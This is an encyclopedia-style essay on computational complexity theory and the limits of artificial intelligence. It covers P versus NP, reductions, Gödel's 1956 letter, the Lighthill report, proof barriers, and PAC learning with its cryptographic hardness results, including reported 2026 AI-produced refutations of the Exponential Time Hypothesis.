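# Computational complexity and the limits of artificial intelligence

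## What makes a problem computationally hard

Computational complexity theory is the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies how many steps and how much memory a computer needs to solve a problem, and how both amounts grow as the problem gets larger. It developed from the 1960s on out of computability theory, which Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and Kurt Gödel created in the 1930s to find out which problems a mechanical procedure can solve at all.

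An artificial intelligence that runs on a computer is a program, so any limit on all programs also applies to it. The same is true of a superintelligence, a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. How much such limits would restrict a machine in practice is disputed. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that complexity theory bears on whether machines can think, what a reasoner can know and when learning from experience is possible. Understanding that argument, or its critics, requires a few definitions and a clear idea of what a "hardness" result covers.

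### How cost grows with size

A problem is computable if some program always halts with the right answer, however long it takes. Aaronson points out that almost every problem people want solved is computable, so the test is of little help in practice. Perfect chess is computable, and so is the shortest tour of a thousand cities. A program could find the tour by adding up the distances for every possible order and keeping the shortest, but it would finish far too late to be useful.

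Complexity theorists study how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input, n. By "problem" they mean an infinite collection of questions of the same form. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest round trip through any given list of cities, where n is the number of cities. Finding the shortest round trip through 14 particular German cities is a single instance of that problem.

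The table gives the running time of three imaginary algorithms on a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

| Input size n | n steps | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00000001 seconds | 0.000001 seconds | 0.000001 seconds |
| 50 | 0.00000005 seconds | 0.000125 seconds | 1.1 million seconds (13 days) |
| 100 | 0.0000001 seconds | 0.001 seconds | 1.3 × 10²¹ seconds (40 trillion years) |

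An algorithm that takes n³ steps and one that takes 2ⁿ steps need about the same time when n = 10. At n = 100, on a machine that performs a billion steps per second, the n³ algorithm finishes in a millisecond, while the 2ⁿ algorithm needs almost three thousand times the present age of the universe. Better hardware barely helps the 2ⁿ algorithm. A machine a million times faster would increase the input length it can handle in the same time by only about 20, whereas the n³ algorithm could handle inputs a hundred times as long.

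An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on an input of size n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. It runs in exponential time if the number grows like 2ⁿ. Theorists use polynomial time as a formal stand-in for "feasible" and exponential time for "infeasible". They call a computable problem intractable if it has no polynomial-time algorithm.

The convention of treating polynomial time as efficient and exponential time as inefficient has obvious flaws. Aaronson compares an algorithm that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps with one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The first is exponential, yet it is faster for every input size from 2 up to roughly 30 trillion. Some growth rates, such as n to the power log n, fall in between and are neither polynomial nor exponential. Aaronson defends the convention because it holds under almost any change in the design of the computer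 or the encoding of the input, because a polynomial-time program that calls a polynomial-time subroutine is still polynomial, and because algorithms with running times like n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ hardly ever turn up in practice. The last reason is an observation about the algorithms people have found so far, and no theorem supports it.

### P, NP and the trick of reduction

The standard complexity classes sort yes-or-no questions, but answering such questions can also help solve other kinds of problems. For example, a program that can answer "is there a round trip of at most 2,000 kilometres?" can find the length of the shortest trip by repeating the question with other distances.

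P is the class of yes-or-no problems solvable in polynomial time. One example is whether a driver can get from every town to every other on a map of two-way roads. A program can start in one town, mark every town reachable from there, and check whether any town is left unmarked. The work is roughly proportional to the size of the map.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. Sudoku, extended from the newspaper's 9 × 9 grid to grids of any size, is the friendliest example. Finding a solution may take a very long search, but anyone handed a completed grid can check it quickly, row by row. Another example, and the central one for the theory, is satisfiability: given a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", can some choice of values make the whole formula true? With n variables there are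 2ⁿ choices to try, but only one to check if somebody supplies it. (The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial". Every problem in P is also in NP.)

The definition treats yes and no answers differently. Suppose the question is whether there is a tour of at most 2,000 kilometres. A tour of 1,950 kilometres proves that the answer is yes, but if the answer is no, there may be no short proof.

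These problems are linked by reduction, an efficient translation of one problem into another, so that solving the second solves the first. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), complexity theorist Lance Fortnow uses a problem that makes a good target for a reduction: find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. The general problem, with any network and any group size, is called Clique. Satisfiability can be translated into Clique in a few lines, even though Clique seems to have nothing to do with logic.

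Take a formula with two variables and three clauses, all of which must hold:

(x or y) and (not-x or y) and (x or not-y)

Each entry in each clause becomes a person, making six people in all. Two people are friends if they come from different clauses and their entries do not contradict each other, so "x" is never friends with "not-x", nor "y" with "not-y". Any three mutual friends must come one from each clause, because people from the same clause are never friends. Their entries are also consistent, so they give values that make every clause true. Here "x" from the first clause, "y" from the second and "x" from the third are all friends, which makes x true and y true. Conversely, any values that satisfy the formula give three mutual friends.

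Add a fourth clause, (not-x or not-y), and the formula becomes impossible to satisfy. Correspondingly, among the eight people there are no four mutual friends. The recipe works for any number of clauses and of entries per clause, and the translation is quick, since it only has to compare pairs of people. So a fast algorithm for Clique would give a fast algorithm for satisfiability. (Formulas with two entries per clause happen to be easy anyway. The difficulty starts with three, a version called 3-SAT.)

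A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Satisfiability, 3-SAT, Clique and generalised Sudoku are all NP-complete, and so is the yes-or-no form of the travelling salesman problem, deciding whether a tour exists within a given distance. Finding the shortest tour is NP-hard but not NP-complete, since it is not a yes-or-no question. Fortnow puts the number of NP-complete problems in the tens of thousands. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would put all of NP in P.

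Not every problem that looks hard belongs to this family. Multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps by the method taught in school, but splitting a number back into its prime factors takes far more than polynomial time by the best method known for ordinary computers. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on that gap. Aaronson notes strong evidence that factoring is not NP-complete, which matters for quantum computers.

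### Games, memory and the larger classes

Two-player games appear to pose problems outside NP. White can force a win only if White has a winning answer to every reply Black could make, at every turn, so a single winning line of play doesn't prove that White can do it.

In the game of Hex, two players take turns filling cells on an n × n board, each trying to connect their own pair of opposite sides. A game lasts at most n² moves, so a program can explore the whole tree of possible games while storing only one sequence of moves at a time, reusing the memory when it backs up to try another. This search can take an enormous amount of time, but it needs only a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take. Deciding who wins from a given Hex position is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is in PSPACE and every other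 problem in PSPACE reduces to it.

Chess on an n × n board can go on for exponentially many moves if the rules that cut long games short are removed. A program can still solve the game by listing every position and working backwards from the checkmates. Each square is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so there are at most 13 to the power n² positions. Generalised chess is therefore in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, where the exponent may be n or any fixed power of n, and it is also EXP-complete.

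### What is proved and what is conjectured

P is contained in NP, NP in PSPACE, and PSPACE in EXP. NP is contained in PSPACE because a program can try every candidate proof one at a time, reusing the same memory. PSPACE is contained in EXP because a machine with s bits of memory has only about 2 to the power s different states, and it would loop forever if it repeated one.

Mathematicians have proved that P differs from EXP. They construct a program D that reads the text of any program, runs that program on the same text for 2ⁿ steps, where n is the text's length, and then gives the opposite answer. D needs only exponential time. Suppose some polynomial-time program M always agreed with D. Idle lines can be added to M until its text is long enough for M to finish within 2ⁿ steps. D then runs M to the end and gives the opposite answer, which contradicts the assumption that they always agree.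 It follows that generalised chess has no polynomial-time algorithm.

Since P and EXP differ, at least two neighboring classes in the chain P, NP, PSPACE, EXP must differ, but nobody has proved which. Researchers conjecture that P differs from NP, and the weaker statement that P differs from PSPACE is also still a conjecture. Describing Sudoku, tour problems and satisfiability as intractable assumes that P differs from NP.

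At the beginning of December 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution to P versus NP, still listed the problem as unsolved, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*. The arguments that P and NP differ are reasonable but informal. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives two, that many people have failed to find a fast algorithm for satisfiability and that such an algorithm would make every problem in NP easy. The post acknowledges that neither is a proof.

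Unproven conjectures about hardness call for caution. Researchers had long relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. It holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2 to the power cn steps, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-produced refutation. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives OpenAI's bound on the running time as 2 to a power of the order of n · log log n / √(log n), times a polynomial factor. For large enough n, this exponent is below cn for any fixed c above zero, but the running time still far exceeds any polynomial. OpenAI supplied a machine-checkable proof of a slightly weaker bound, and two computer scientists soon posted simplified versions. The hypothesis's two originators were helping to organise an independent review, according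 to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*.

I would not read this as a crack in P ≠ NP, and specialists mostly do not.

Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, lowered his confidence that P differs from NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it to 96% in November, when both companies published proofs of a related algebraic conjecture. Arguments can no longer assume that satisfiability takes fully exponential time, but they can still assume that it takes more than polynomial time. Experts disagree widely about when a proof of P ≠ NP might come. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, report that Aaronson feels one "is not far". A week later, on Computational Complexity, Fortnow expected none in his lifetime "by man or machine", because a proof has to rule out every possible efficient algorithm.

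### What a hardness result leaves open

Hardness results concern infinite families of inputs. No single Sudoku is NP-complete, and ordinary 8 × 8 chess is not EXP-complete, because it has a finite number of positions. For any finite set of inputs there is a program that stores the answers, so asymptotic theory alone cannot show that a particular input is infeasible to solve. According to Eurasia Review, Keld Helsgaun found a tour through 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003, and by May 2004 researchers had proved that no shorter one exists, using the equivalent of about 85 years of processing time on a single machine. This does not contradict the NP-hardness of the travelling salesman problem. To turn a growth rate into a claim about inputs of a given size, one needs actual numbers, including the constants that the theory usually drops.

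A proof that P = NP might also come with an algorithm too slow for anyone to use. The new 3-SAT algorithms illustrate this problem. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's algorithm begins to beat brute force only at more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables. The source is a minor news site and the figure deserves some suspicion, but it is not absurd. Even at that size, the ratio log log n / √(log n) in OpenAI's bound is about 0.08 (with logarithms to base 2), so a hidden constant of about 12 would cancel the whole saving.

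Hardness results also usually concern the worst case, the most difficult input of each size. If P ≠ NP, then every polynomial-time program for satisfiability fails on infinitely many formulas, because a programmer could fix a finite number by hand. No one has been able to derive from this how common those formulas are, and they might be everywhere or so rare and contrived that nobody encounters one. Fortnow grants that even if P ≠ NP, satisfiability solvers and neural networks could still do well on the problems people care about. Most such programs are heuristics, methods that often work but carry no guarantee for every input.

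Average-case difficulty is a problem's difficulty on inputs drawn from a stated probability distribution, and it is undefined without one. It can differ from worst-case difficulty even for easy problems. Quicksort, a standard sorting method, takes about n² steps on the worst orderings of n items and about n log n on a random ordering. Encryption requires average-case difficulty, because a cipher that resists attack only for a few unusual keys protects almost nobody. Average-case hardness may also be a stronger assumption than worst-case hardness. Cryptographers rely on pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random string into a long one that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random string. Their existence would imply P ≠ NP, but as Aaronson notes, it is unknown whether P ≠ NP implies their existence.

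Most of these results are about exact answers. By June 2003 the Swedish team knew that Helsgaun's tour, at 855,597 units, was at most 69 units longer than the best possible, an error of less than 0.01 per cent and close enough for a delivery company. When a detour is never shorter than the direct route, a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a tour at most one and a half times as long as the shortest. Other problems are hard even to approximate. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for Clique can guarantee finding a group of mutual friends even a thousandth the size of the largest one in the network.

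## From what can be computed to what can be computed in time, 1956 to 1973

In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert hoped for a mechanical procedure that could decide the truth of any precisely stated mathematical claim. This task is the Entscheidungsproblem, German for "decision problem". Gödel, Church and Turing ended this hope in the 1930s. Gödel proved that no formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules that a program can apply, yields all the true statements of mathematics and no false ones. Church and Turing then proved that no program can even determine whether a standard system proves a given statement, disproves it or leaves it open.

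Turing distinguished his result from Gödel's in a passage that the blog post *godels lost letter* (2009) quotes. Gödel had found statements with neither a proof nor a disproof. If there were no such statements, a program could test any statement by going through every possible proof in order of length until it found a proof of the statement or of its negation. Gödel's theorem rules out that method, but it doesn't rule out some other test for whether a statement is provable. Turing showed that no such test exists. In modern terms, the test could be used to predict whether any given program halts, because for every program one can write a formula that is provable exactly when the program halts. A programmer could then write a program that gets the prediction about itself and does the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

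Searching through all possible proofs succeeds whenever a proof exists. If none exists, the search runs forever, and nobody can tell whether it will never end or just needs more time. Limiting the length of the proof guarantees that the search ends, so the remaining question is how long it takes.

### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

Gödel raised the question of speed in a letter to John von Neumann dated 20 March 1956. Von Neumann, a mathematician who had helped design some of the first computers, had cancer and died the next year.

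Gödel (1956) considered a machine that takes a formula F of first-order logic (the standard logic of "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists") and a number n, and decides whether F has a proof n symbols long. He let φ(n) be the number of steps the machine needs on the worst formula, and asked how fast φ(n) grows for the best possible machine.

Such a machine exists. If the symbols are 0s and 1s, a program can check each of the 2ⁿ strings of length n to see whether it is a valid proof of F. For n = 1000, less than a page of print, there are about 10³⁰¹ strings. A computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about 10²⁹² seconds, and Aaronson remarks that the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before then. If φ(n) were instead 1000n², a computer doing a billion steps a second would take one second for n = 1000 and less than twelve days for n = 1,000,000.

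If φ(n) really grew like kn or kn², for some constant k, Gödel wrote, a machine could completely replace "the mental work of a mathematician" on yes-or-no questions, apart from setting up the axioms. One would choose n so large that if the machine found nothing, there would be no sense in thinking further about the problem. Turing's theorem would still be true, but mathematicians would seldom have reason to care. (The AI systems that proved theorems in 2025 and 2026 came with no guarantee of this kind.)

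Most complexity theorists now assume that no such method exists. Gödel thought it quite possible that one did, for two reasons. First, the only lower bound he could get by generalising the undecidability proof was φ(n) ≥ kn, which is very weak. Second, growth like kn amounts to cutting a search through N candidates down to about log N steps, and such reductions already happen elsewhere in mathematics. His example was deciding whether some perfect square leaves a given remainder when divided by a prime p. Brute force tries the numbers up to p, while a method based on Gauss's law of quadratic reciprocity needs a number of steps closer to the number of digits in p.

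He also asked how hard it is to test whether a number is prime. Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena answered that in 2002 with a polynomial-time algorithm. His broader question of how far one can improve on exhaustive search for combinatorial problems in general is still open. Aaronson notes that Gödel's question about proofs becomes P versus NP if we replace n and n² with any fixed power of n.

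The bounded proof problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because a computer can check a proposed proof line by line in polynomial time. It is also as hard as anything in NP, because a fast way to find short proofs would solve satisfiability quickly. Any satisfiability formula can be turned into the statement "some choice of values makes this formula true". If such a choice exists, the statement has a short proof, which consists of writing down the values and working out the result. If no such choice exists, a sound system has no proof of the statement.

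The letter played no part in creating complexity theory. It was among von Neumann's papers at the Library of Congress, and Gödel's editors learned of it only in May 1988. Urquhart, in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, writes that Gödel's question can be seen as the first formulation of P versus NP. He also notes that von Neumann had asked about the complexity of a decision procedure for elementary algebra and geometry as early as 1949.

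### "Good" algorithms and universal problems

Jack Edmonds came to the question of what can be computed in a reasonable time through a problem about pairs. Suppose a hostel has only double rooms, and only certain guests are willing to share with each other. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs the manager can make. A hundred guests who all get along can pair off in about 3 × 10⁷⁸ ways, which is far too many to try one by one.

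The French mathematician Claude Berge had shown that an arrangement can be improved step by step by finding a chain of guests that begins and ends with someone unpaired, and whose links alternate between two guests who could share and two who already do. Swapping partners along the chain produces one more pair, and if there is no such chain, the arrangement is already the best possible. But looking for chains by trial and error can itself take exponential time, because of loops with an odd number of guests. In 1965 Edmonds showed in *Paths, Trees, and Flowers* that the search can treat each such loop as a single guest and unpack it later. His method takes at most about n⁴ steps. For a hundred guests that is 100 million steps, which would take a tenth of a second on the imaginary computer above.

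In 1965 Jack Edmonds called an algorithm "good" if its running time grew algebraically (polynomially, in today's terms) with the size of the input. Mathematicians were used to asking whether a finite procedure existed, he wrote, and might not take seriously the question of a "better-than-finite" one. For practical purposes, he argued, the difference between algebraic and exponential growth is "often more crucial than the difference between finite and non-finite". The same year, Alan Cobham independently singled out the functions computable in polynomial time as a natural class, since the class stays the same under reasonable changes of machine.

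This left many problems with an exponential algorithm and no known good one, and no sign that they had anything to do with each other. Stephen Cook supplied the connection in 1971, in a paper on the complexity of theorem proving. He showed that satisfiability is universal for NP, by a construction that works for any problem in the class:

1. Take the program that checks proposed proofs for the problem. It runs in polynomial time.
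2. Picture the full record of one run as a table, with a row for each step and a column for each memory cell. Introduce true-or-false variables for the contents of every cell, including the cells that hold the unknown proof.
3. Each entry depends on only a few entries in the row above. Short clauses can therefore force every row to follow correctly from the one before, and a last clause requires the program to answer "yes".

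Some choice of values satisfies the resulting formula exactly when some proposed proof passes the check. The translation is fast because the table has only polynomially many entries. In 1972, Richard Karp used reductions to show that 21 problems, including Clique, are NP-complete. Leonid Levin, working in the Soviet Union without knowledge of Cook's result, published a similar theorem in 1973. Practitioners in scheduling, network design and logic had been stuck on problems that could be quickly translated into one another.

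### Why "polynomial" came to mean "feasible"

Edmonds wrote that it would be unfortunate if rigid use of his criterion discouraged work on algorithms that fail it or are not known to meet it. He gave the simplex method as an example. This is a standard procedure for linear programming, the problem of making the best use of limited resources when costs and constraints are all proportional to quantities. Victor Klee and George Minty showed in 1972 that the method can take exponential time on specially built inputs, but it is fast on most problems that arise in practice.

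Aaronson also has a more general reply to the awkward cases mentioned earlier, such as 1.00000001ⁿ steps against n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. He describes the polynomial–exponential gap as a middle ground between two other kinds of gap. A difference such as n steps against 2n is too small to matter in theory, because a new chip or a different encoding of the input can erase it. The difference between finite and infinite is too coarse, because it ignores distinctions that people care about. For example, finding a proof of bounded length and checking one are both computable, so computability theory treats them alike. Of the three gaps, only the polynomial–exponential one survives changes of hardware and, assuming P ≠ NP, still separates the two tasks.

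Arguments of this type also reached beyond mathematics early on. In a 1972 letter to the logician Hao Wang, Gödel predicted a theorem that the laws of physics could not, within geological time, form a human body from a random distribution of particles, though he did not deny that it could happen eventually. Aaronson sides with the biologists against Gödel, and observes that complexity theory is far from being able to prove anything of the kind. The same difficulty affects claims that a machine would need an impossibly long time to do some task. It is easy to show that blind search would take too long, but usually no one can show that every other method would too.

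### The combinatorial explosion

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council, which funded most of the country's university research in artificial intelligence, asked Sir James Lighthill for an outsider's view of the field. Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician known for his work on fluids, spent two months on the survey. The council published it the next year with four commentaries, and the whole symposium is now known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

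Lighthill, a mathematician, found "a pronounced feeling of disappointment" among researchers and singled out one general cause, their failure to recognise the implications of the "combinatorial explosion". As a system's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine its elements grows explosively. Programmers in the 1950s and early 1960s had hoped to prove theorems by running the procedures that mathematical logic suggested, but the explosion quickly cancelled out every gain in computer power. Terry Winograd's program, which could converse about coloured blocks on a table, impressed Lighthill. But it needed a large computer and was slow even in this tiny world, and he expected the explosion to prevent its extension to a much wider one.

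The psychologist Stuart Sutherland, replying in the same volume, considered this the only serious argument against basic AI research. He explained that n alternatives at each of r steps give nʳ paths. Ten alternatives at each of 20 steps give 10²⁰ paths, and a computer that examined a billion a second would need about 3,200 years to examine them all. Sutherland wrote that AI researchers had known this for years and used heuristics for that reason. The computer scientist Roger Needham gave the example of going first to London to get from Cambridge to Edinburgh. This rule is not always right, but it avoids a search through every road in England.

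John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that the field had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and that "heuristic" ordinarily meant a device for reducing it. He admitted that some people had been briefly over-optimistic about general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems.

How much a heuristic helps depends on how it changes the growth of the search. If it discards seven of the ten alternatives at every step, a search 20 steps deep falls from 3,200 years to about three and a half seconds. At 40 steps, the search still takes nearly 400 years with the same heuristic, because the time grows exponentially, tripling with each step. A heuristic may also discard the answer. Some heuristics avoid that risk. Needham cited a theorem by Hart, Nilsson and Raphael that a search guided by estimates of the remaining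 distance still finds a shortest route, provided the estimates are never too high, but no such theorem covered common sense or conversation.

Lighthill used "heuristics" to mean stores of human knowledge about a particular subject, so he credited the intelligence in a chess program to the people who wrote its rules for judging positions. Sutherland replied that a heuristic's origin did not affect its scientific interest, though he conceded that there was no solution in sight to the problem of making a program create its own. He also said that nobody could yet know whether heuristics could cope with very large bodies of knowledge.

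Lighthill's mathematical argument was weak. A huge number of combinations does not make a problem hard, as Edmonds had shown for pairing problems, and Lighthill offered no argument that language or planning lacked a similar shortcut. His real evidence was the record of failed projects. Even if he had proved the problems hard, heuristics could still have performed well on them. Generalised chess, for example, provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. Lighthill was discouraged that the best programs in 1972 played at the level of an English county club player, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, without playing perfect chess.

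His forecast held up better than his argument. He reported a general view that systems able to learn across a large body of knowledge were not realistic in the twentieth century, and he declined to speculate beyond that. The report damaged confidence in AI among British academics and funders for almost a decade.

### Why nobody has proved that P differs from NP

The work of Cook, Levin and Karp let later critics of AI try to show that a task was NP-hard, which was a stronger argument than counting combinations. But concluding that the task is infeasible then depends on P ≠ NP, which no one has proved in more than half a century of trying. Aaronson describes three "barriers", each of which rules out a large family of techniques for proving it.

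**Relativization.** The proofs that no program can predict whether every program halts and that P differs from EXP both use diagonalization, the construction of a program that does the opposite of what another program does. Such a proof runs the other program without examining how it works, so it still holds if every program can consult an "oracle", an imaginary subroutine that answers questions of some fixed kind in one step. In the 1970s Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that the answer to P versus NP depends on the oracle. P and NP are equal with an oracle for a PSPACE-complete problem, such as deciding who wins from a given Hex position. They differ with an oracle that accepts at most one of the 2ⁿ strings of each length n, because checking a string takes one question but finding the accepted one can take 2ⁿ. A proof that holds for every oracle therefore cannot settle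 whether P equals NP.

**Natural proofs.** Another plan is to find a property that no easily computed function has, and then show that some NP problem has it. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich considered properties that most random functions have and that a program can test for efficiently. A test for such a property would distinguish truly random functions from the pseudorandom ones that cryptographers use. Most theorists believe that no efficient test can do that. If cryptography is as secure as they think, the hardness of the problems it relies on rules out this kind of proof.

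**Algebrization.** By the 1990s researchers had found techniques that get past the first barrier by turning logical formulas into polynomials. Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed in 2008 that these techniques can't settle P versus NP on their own. They defined oracles that also answer algebraic questions, and the techniques work equally well with all of them, even though the answer to P versus NP depends on the oracle.

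None of this shows that P ≠ NP is unprovable, or makes it less likely to be true. A proof would have to use some feature of real computation that all three families of techniques miss.

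## When learning is infeasible despite enough data, 1984 to 1995

When Lighthill and his critics argued in 1973 about whether machines could learn across a large body of knowledge, they had no theory of the resources learning requires. Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard, proposed one in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). He counted a program as learned if a machine acquired it by any means other than explicit programming, and asked which kinds of program a machine could learn in a polynomial number of steps.

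Valiant's learner tries to recognise a concept, such as "elephant", from random examples. The examples may follow any probability distribution, which the learner need not know. In the version that later became standard, each example comes with the correct label, yes or no, and the learner then has to label new inputs from the same distribution. Valiant's own learner received only positive examples, but it could also ask an expert questions.

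Some kinds of elephant may be so rare that none appears among the examples, so the learner is allowed to make errors on a small fraction ε of inputs. The examples may also be unrepresentative by bad luck, so the learner is allowed to fail altogether with a small probability δ. The theory is usually called PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct".

### How many examples are enough

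Suppose the learner considers a finite set H of hypotheses, one of which is true, and picks any hypothesis that fits all m examples. A short argument, which Aaronson gives in this form, shows how large m has to be:

1. Call a hypothesis bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. It labels one random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε, and m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
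2. H contains at most |H| bad hypotheses, where |H| is the size of H. The chance that any of them fits all the examples is therefore below |H| · e^(−εm).
3. This is no more than δ once m reaches (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ).

About 7,600 examples are enough for a learner that considers 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, tolerates 1% error and accepts a 0.1% chance of failure. The natural logarithm of 2¹⁰⁰ is about 69.3 and that of 1,000 is about 6.9, so m is about 76.2 divided by 0.01. With 2²⁰⁰ hypotheses, about 14,600 examples are enough.

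So relatively few examples are enough, but the bound gives no method for finding a hypothesis that fits them. A computer that tried 10¹⁸ hypotheses a second would need about 40,000 years to try all 2¹⁰⁰, and about 5 × 10³⁴ years to try 2²⁰⁰.

Sometimes there is a shortcut, as Edmonds had found for pairing problems. Suppose mushrooms have 63 yes-or-no features, and the edible ones are exactly those that pass some checklist, such as "brown, ringed, not spotted". A checklist can require, forbid or ignore each feature, so there are 3⁶³ possible checklists, close to 2¹⁰⁰. The learner starts with a checklist that both requires and forbids every feature, then crosses out each entry that an edible example violates. Edible mushrooms never violate an entry on the true checklist, so all the true entries survive, and the remaining checklist fits all the data. With 7,600 examples, this takes fewer than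 a million comparisons, which a computer can do in about a millisecond.

Valiant proved that the same method works for more complicated rules, in which each entry is itself a short "or" clause. In one of his examples, a robot that had such a rule for recognising elephants could teach it to all the other robots by calling out "elephant" whenever one appeared.

### Functions that look random

Valiant suspected that these shortcuts work only for limited classes of functions, and his evidence came from cryptography. A good cipher must be easy for its users to compute. Yet an attacker who has seen many messages with their encrypted versions still cannot work out how to encrypt the next one, so having plenty of examples of an easily computed function is not always enough to learn it.

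Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali generalized this idea in *How to Construct Random Functions*. They constructed families of pseudorandom functions, in which a short secret string called the seed determines each function. Anyone who has the seed can compute the function quickly. Without it, no polynomial-time test can distinguish the function from a truly random one, whose value at each input is set by coin toss, even if the test can query the function at chosen inputs. The construction works from any one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse even on random inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate.

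Now suppose that some polynomial-time learner could study examples of a pseudorandom function with yes-or-no values and then predict new values with 99% accuracy. That leads to a contradiction:

1. Take a sealed box that contains either a pseudorandom function with an unknown seed or a truly random function.
2. Feed the box random inputs, and give the learner the answers as its examples.
3. Have the learner predict the answers for 100 new inputs, then feed those to the box and compare.
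4. If the box contains the pseudorandom function, about 99 predictions will be right. If it contains a random function, the coin tosses for the new inputs have nothing to do with the earlier ones, so about 50 will be right, however clever the learner is.
5. Answer "pseudorandom" if more than 75 are right. This is a fast test that almost always tells the two kinds of function apart, and there is supposed to be no such test. Hence there is no such learner.

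A seed of 100 bits allows 2¹⁰⁰ functions, so by the calculation above about 7,600 examples are enough to determine the function's values on nearly all inputs. As the seed gets longer, the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to its length, but the time needed to learn from them grows faster than any polynomial. Letting the learner choose the inputs doesn't help, because even then no efficient test can tell a pseudorandom function from a random one.

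Pseudorandom functions are also hard to learn on average, since the learner fails for a typical seed and on typical inputs. If one-way functions exist, neither a faster processor nor more data would enable a polynomial-time learner to learn all such functions.

### Learning as codebreaking

A pseudorandom function might still be the kind of complicated program that never comes up in practice. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant looked for the simplest rules that are hard to learn, and found them by treating an eavesdropper as a learner.

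In public-key cryptography, Alice publishes a recipe for encrypting messages to her and keeps secret the number needed to decrypt them. In a tiny example of RSA, a widely used system, Alice multiplies the primes 3 and 11 and publishes the product, 33, together with the exponent 3. To send her the message 4, Bob computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. Alice raises 31 to her secret exponent, 7, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which is Bob's message. Anyone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can easily calculate the secret exponent. When the primes have hundreds of digits, nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to find it from the published numbers.

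Eve, who is listening in, can use the published recipe to encrypt any number of messages. Each one gives her an example of the decryption rule: 8 decrypts to 2, 27 to 3, and 31 to 4. If she could learn the rule from such examples, she could read Alice's messages. The task is fair because the rule Alice uses is short. If Alice and Bob had instead shared a long table of random bits in advance, there would be no short rule for Eve to find.

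To get a yes-or-no learning problem, Kearns and Valiant asked whether the original message is odd. An earlier theorem had shown that answering this correctly slightly more often than chance is as hard as recovering the whole message. They also simplified the rule to be learned by putting more information in each example. In the toy case, Eve can square 31 repeatedly, keeping the remainders, to get 31, 4 and 16. If the example lists these numbers, decryption only has to multiply the ones that the secret exponent selects and take the remainder. The secret exponent, 7, is 1 + 2 + 4, so it selects all three, and 31 × 4 × 16 = 1,984 leaves the remainder 4 again.

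A Boolean formula of polynomial length can express the remaining rule. So can a threshold circuit with a fixed number of layers, which Kearns and Valiant describe as a simplified form of neural network. They proved a similar result for finite automata, machines that read an input symbol by symbol and have no memory beyond their current state, which is one of a limited number. A polynomial-time learner for any of these three classes could be used to break RSA, whatever form its hypotheses take and even if it does only slightly better than guessing.

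The result depends on RSA being secure, and a large quantum computer could break RSA with the factoring method that Peter Shor found in 1994. Kearns and Valiant also described a general method that starts from any encryption function with a secret shortcut for reversing it, so the argument works with any such function that quantum computers can't reverse. More importantly, they showed only that each class contains some hard rules, not that most formulas or most small networks are hard to learn, and cryptographers had designed those hard rules to hide their pattern. The later claim that no feasible process could learn human-like AI from data therefore needs a separate argument.

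### The problem of induction

In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what justifies drawing conclusions about the future from the past. If 500 ravens have all been black, why expect the next one to be black? Valiant's assumptions allow a numerical answer. If at least 1% of ravens were not black, a random sample of 500 would be entirely black less than 0.7% of the time.

The bound on m extends this reasoning to a whole set of hypotheses. Aaronson also considers it close to a mathematical justification of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. Identifying one of |H| hypotheses takes about log₂|H| bits, so every member of a small set has a short description. If the set is too large for the amount of data, some false hypothesis will probably fit by luck.

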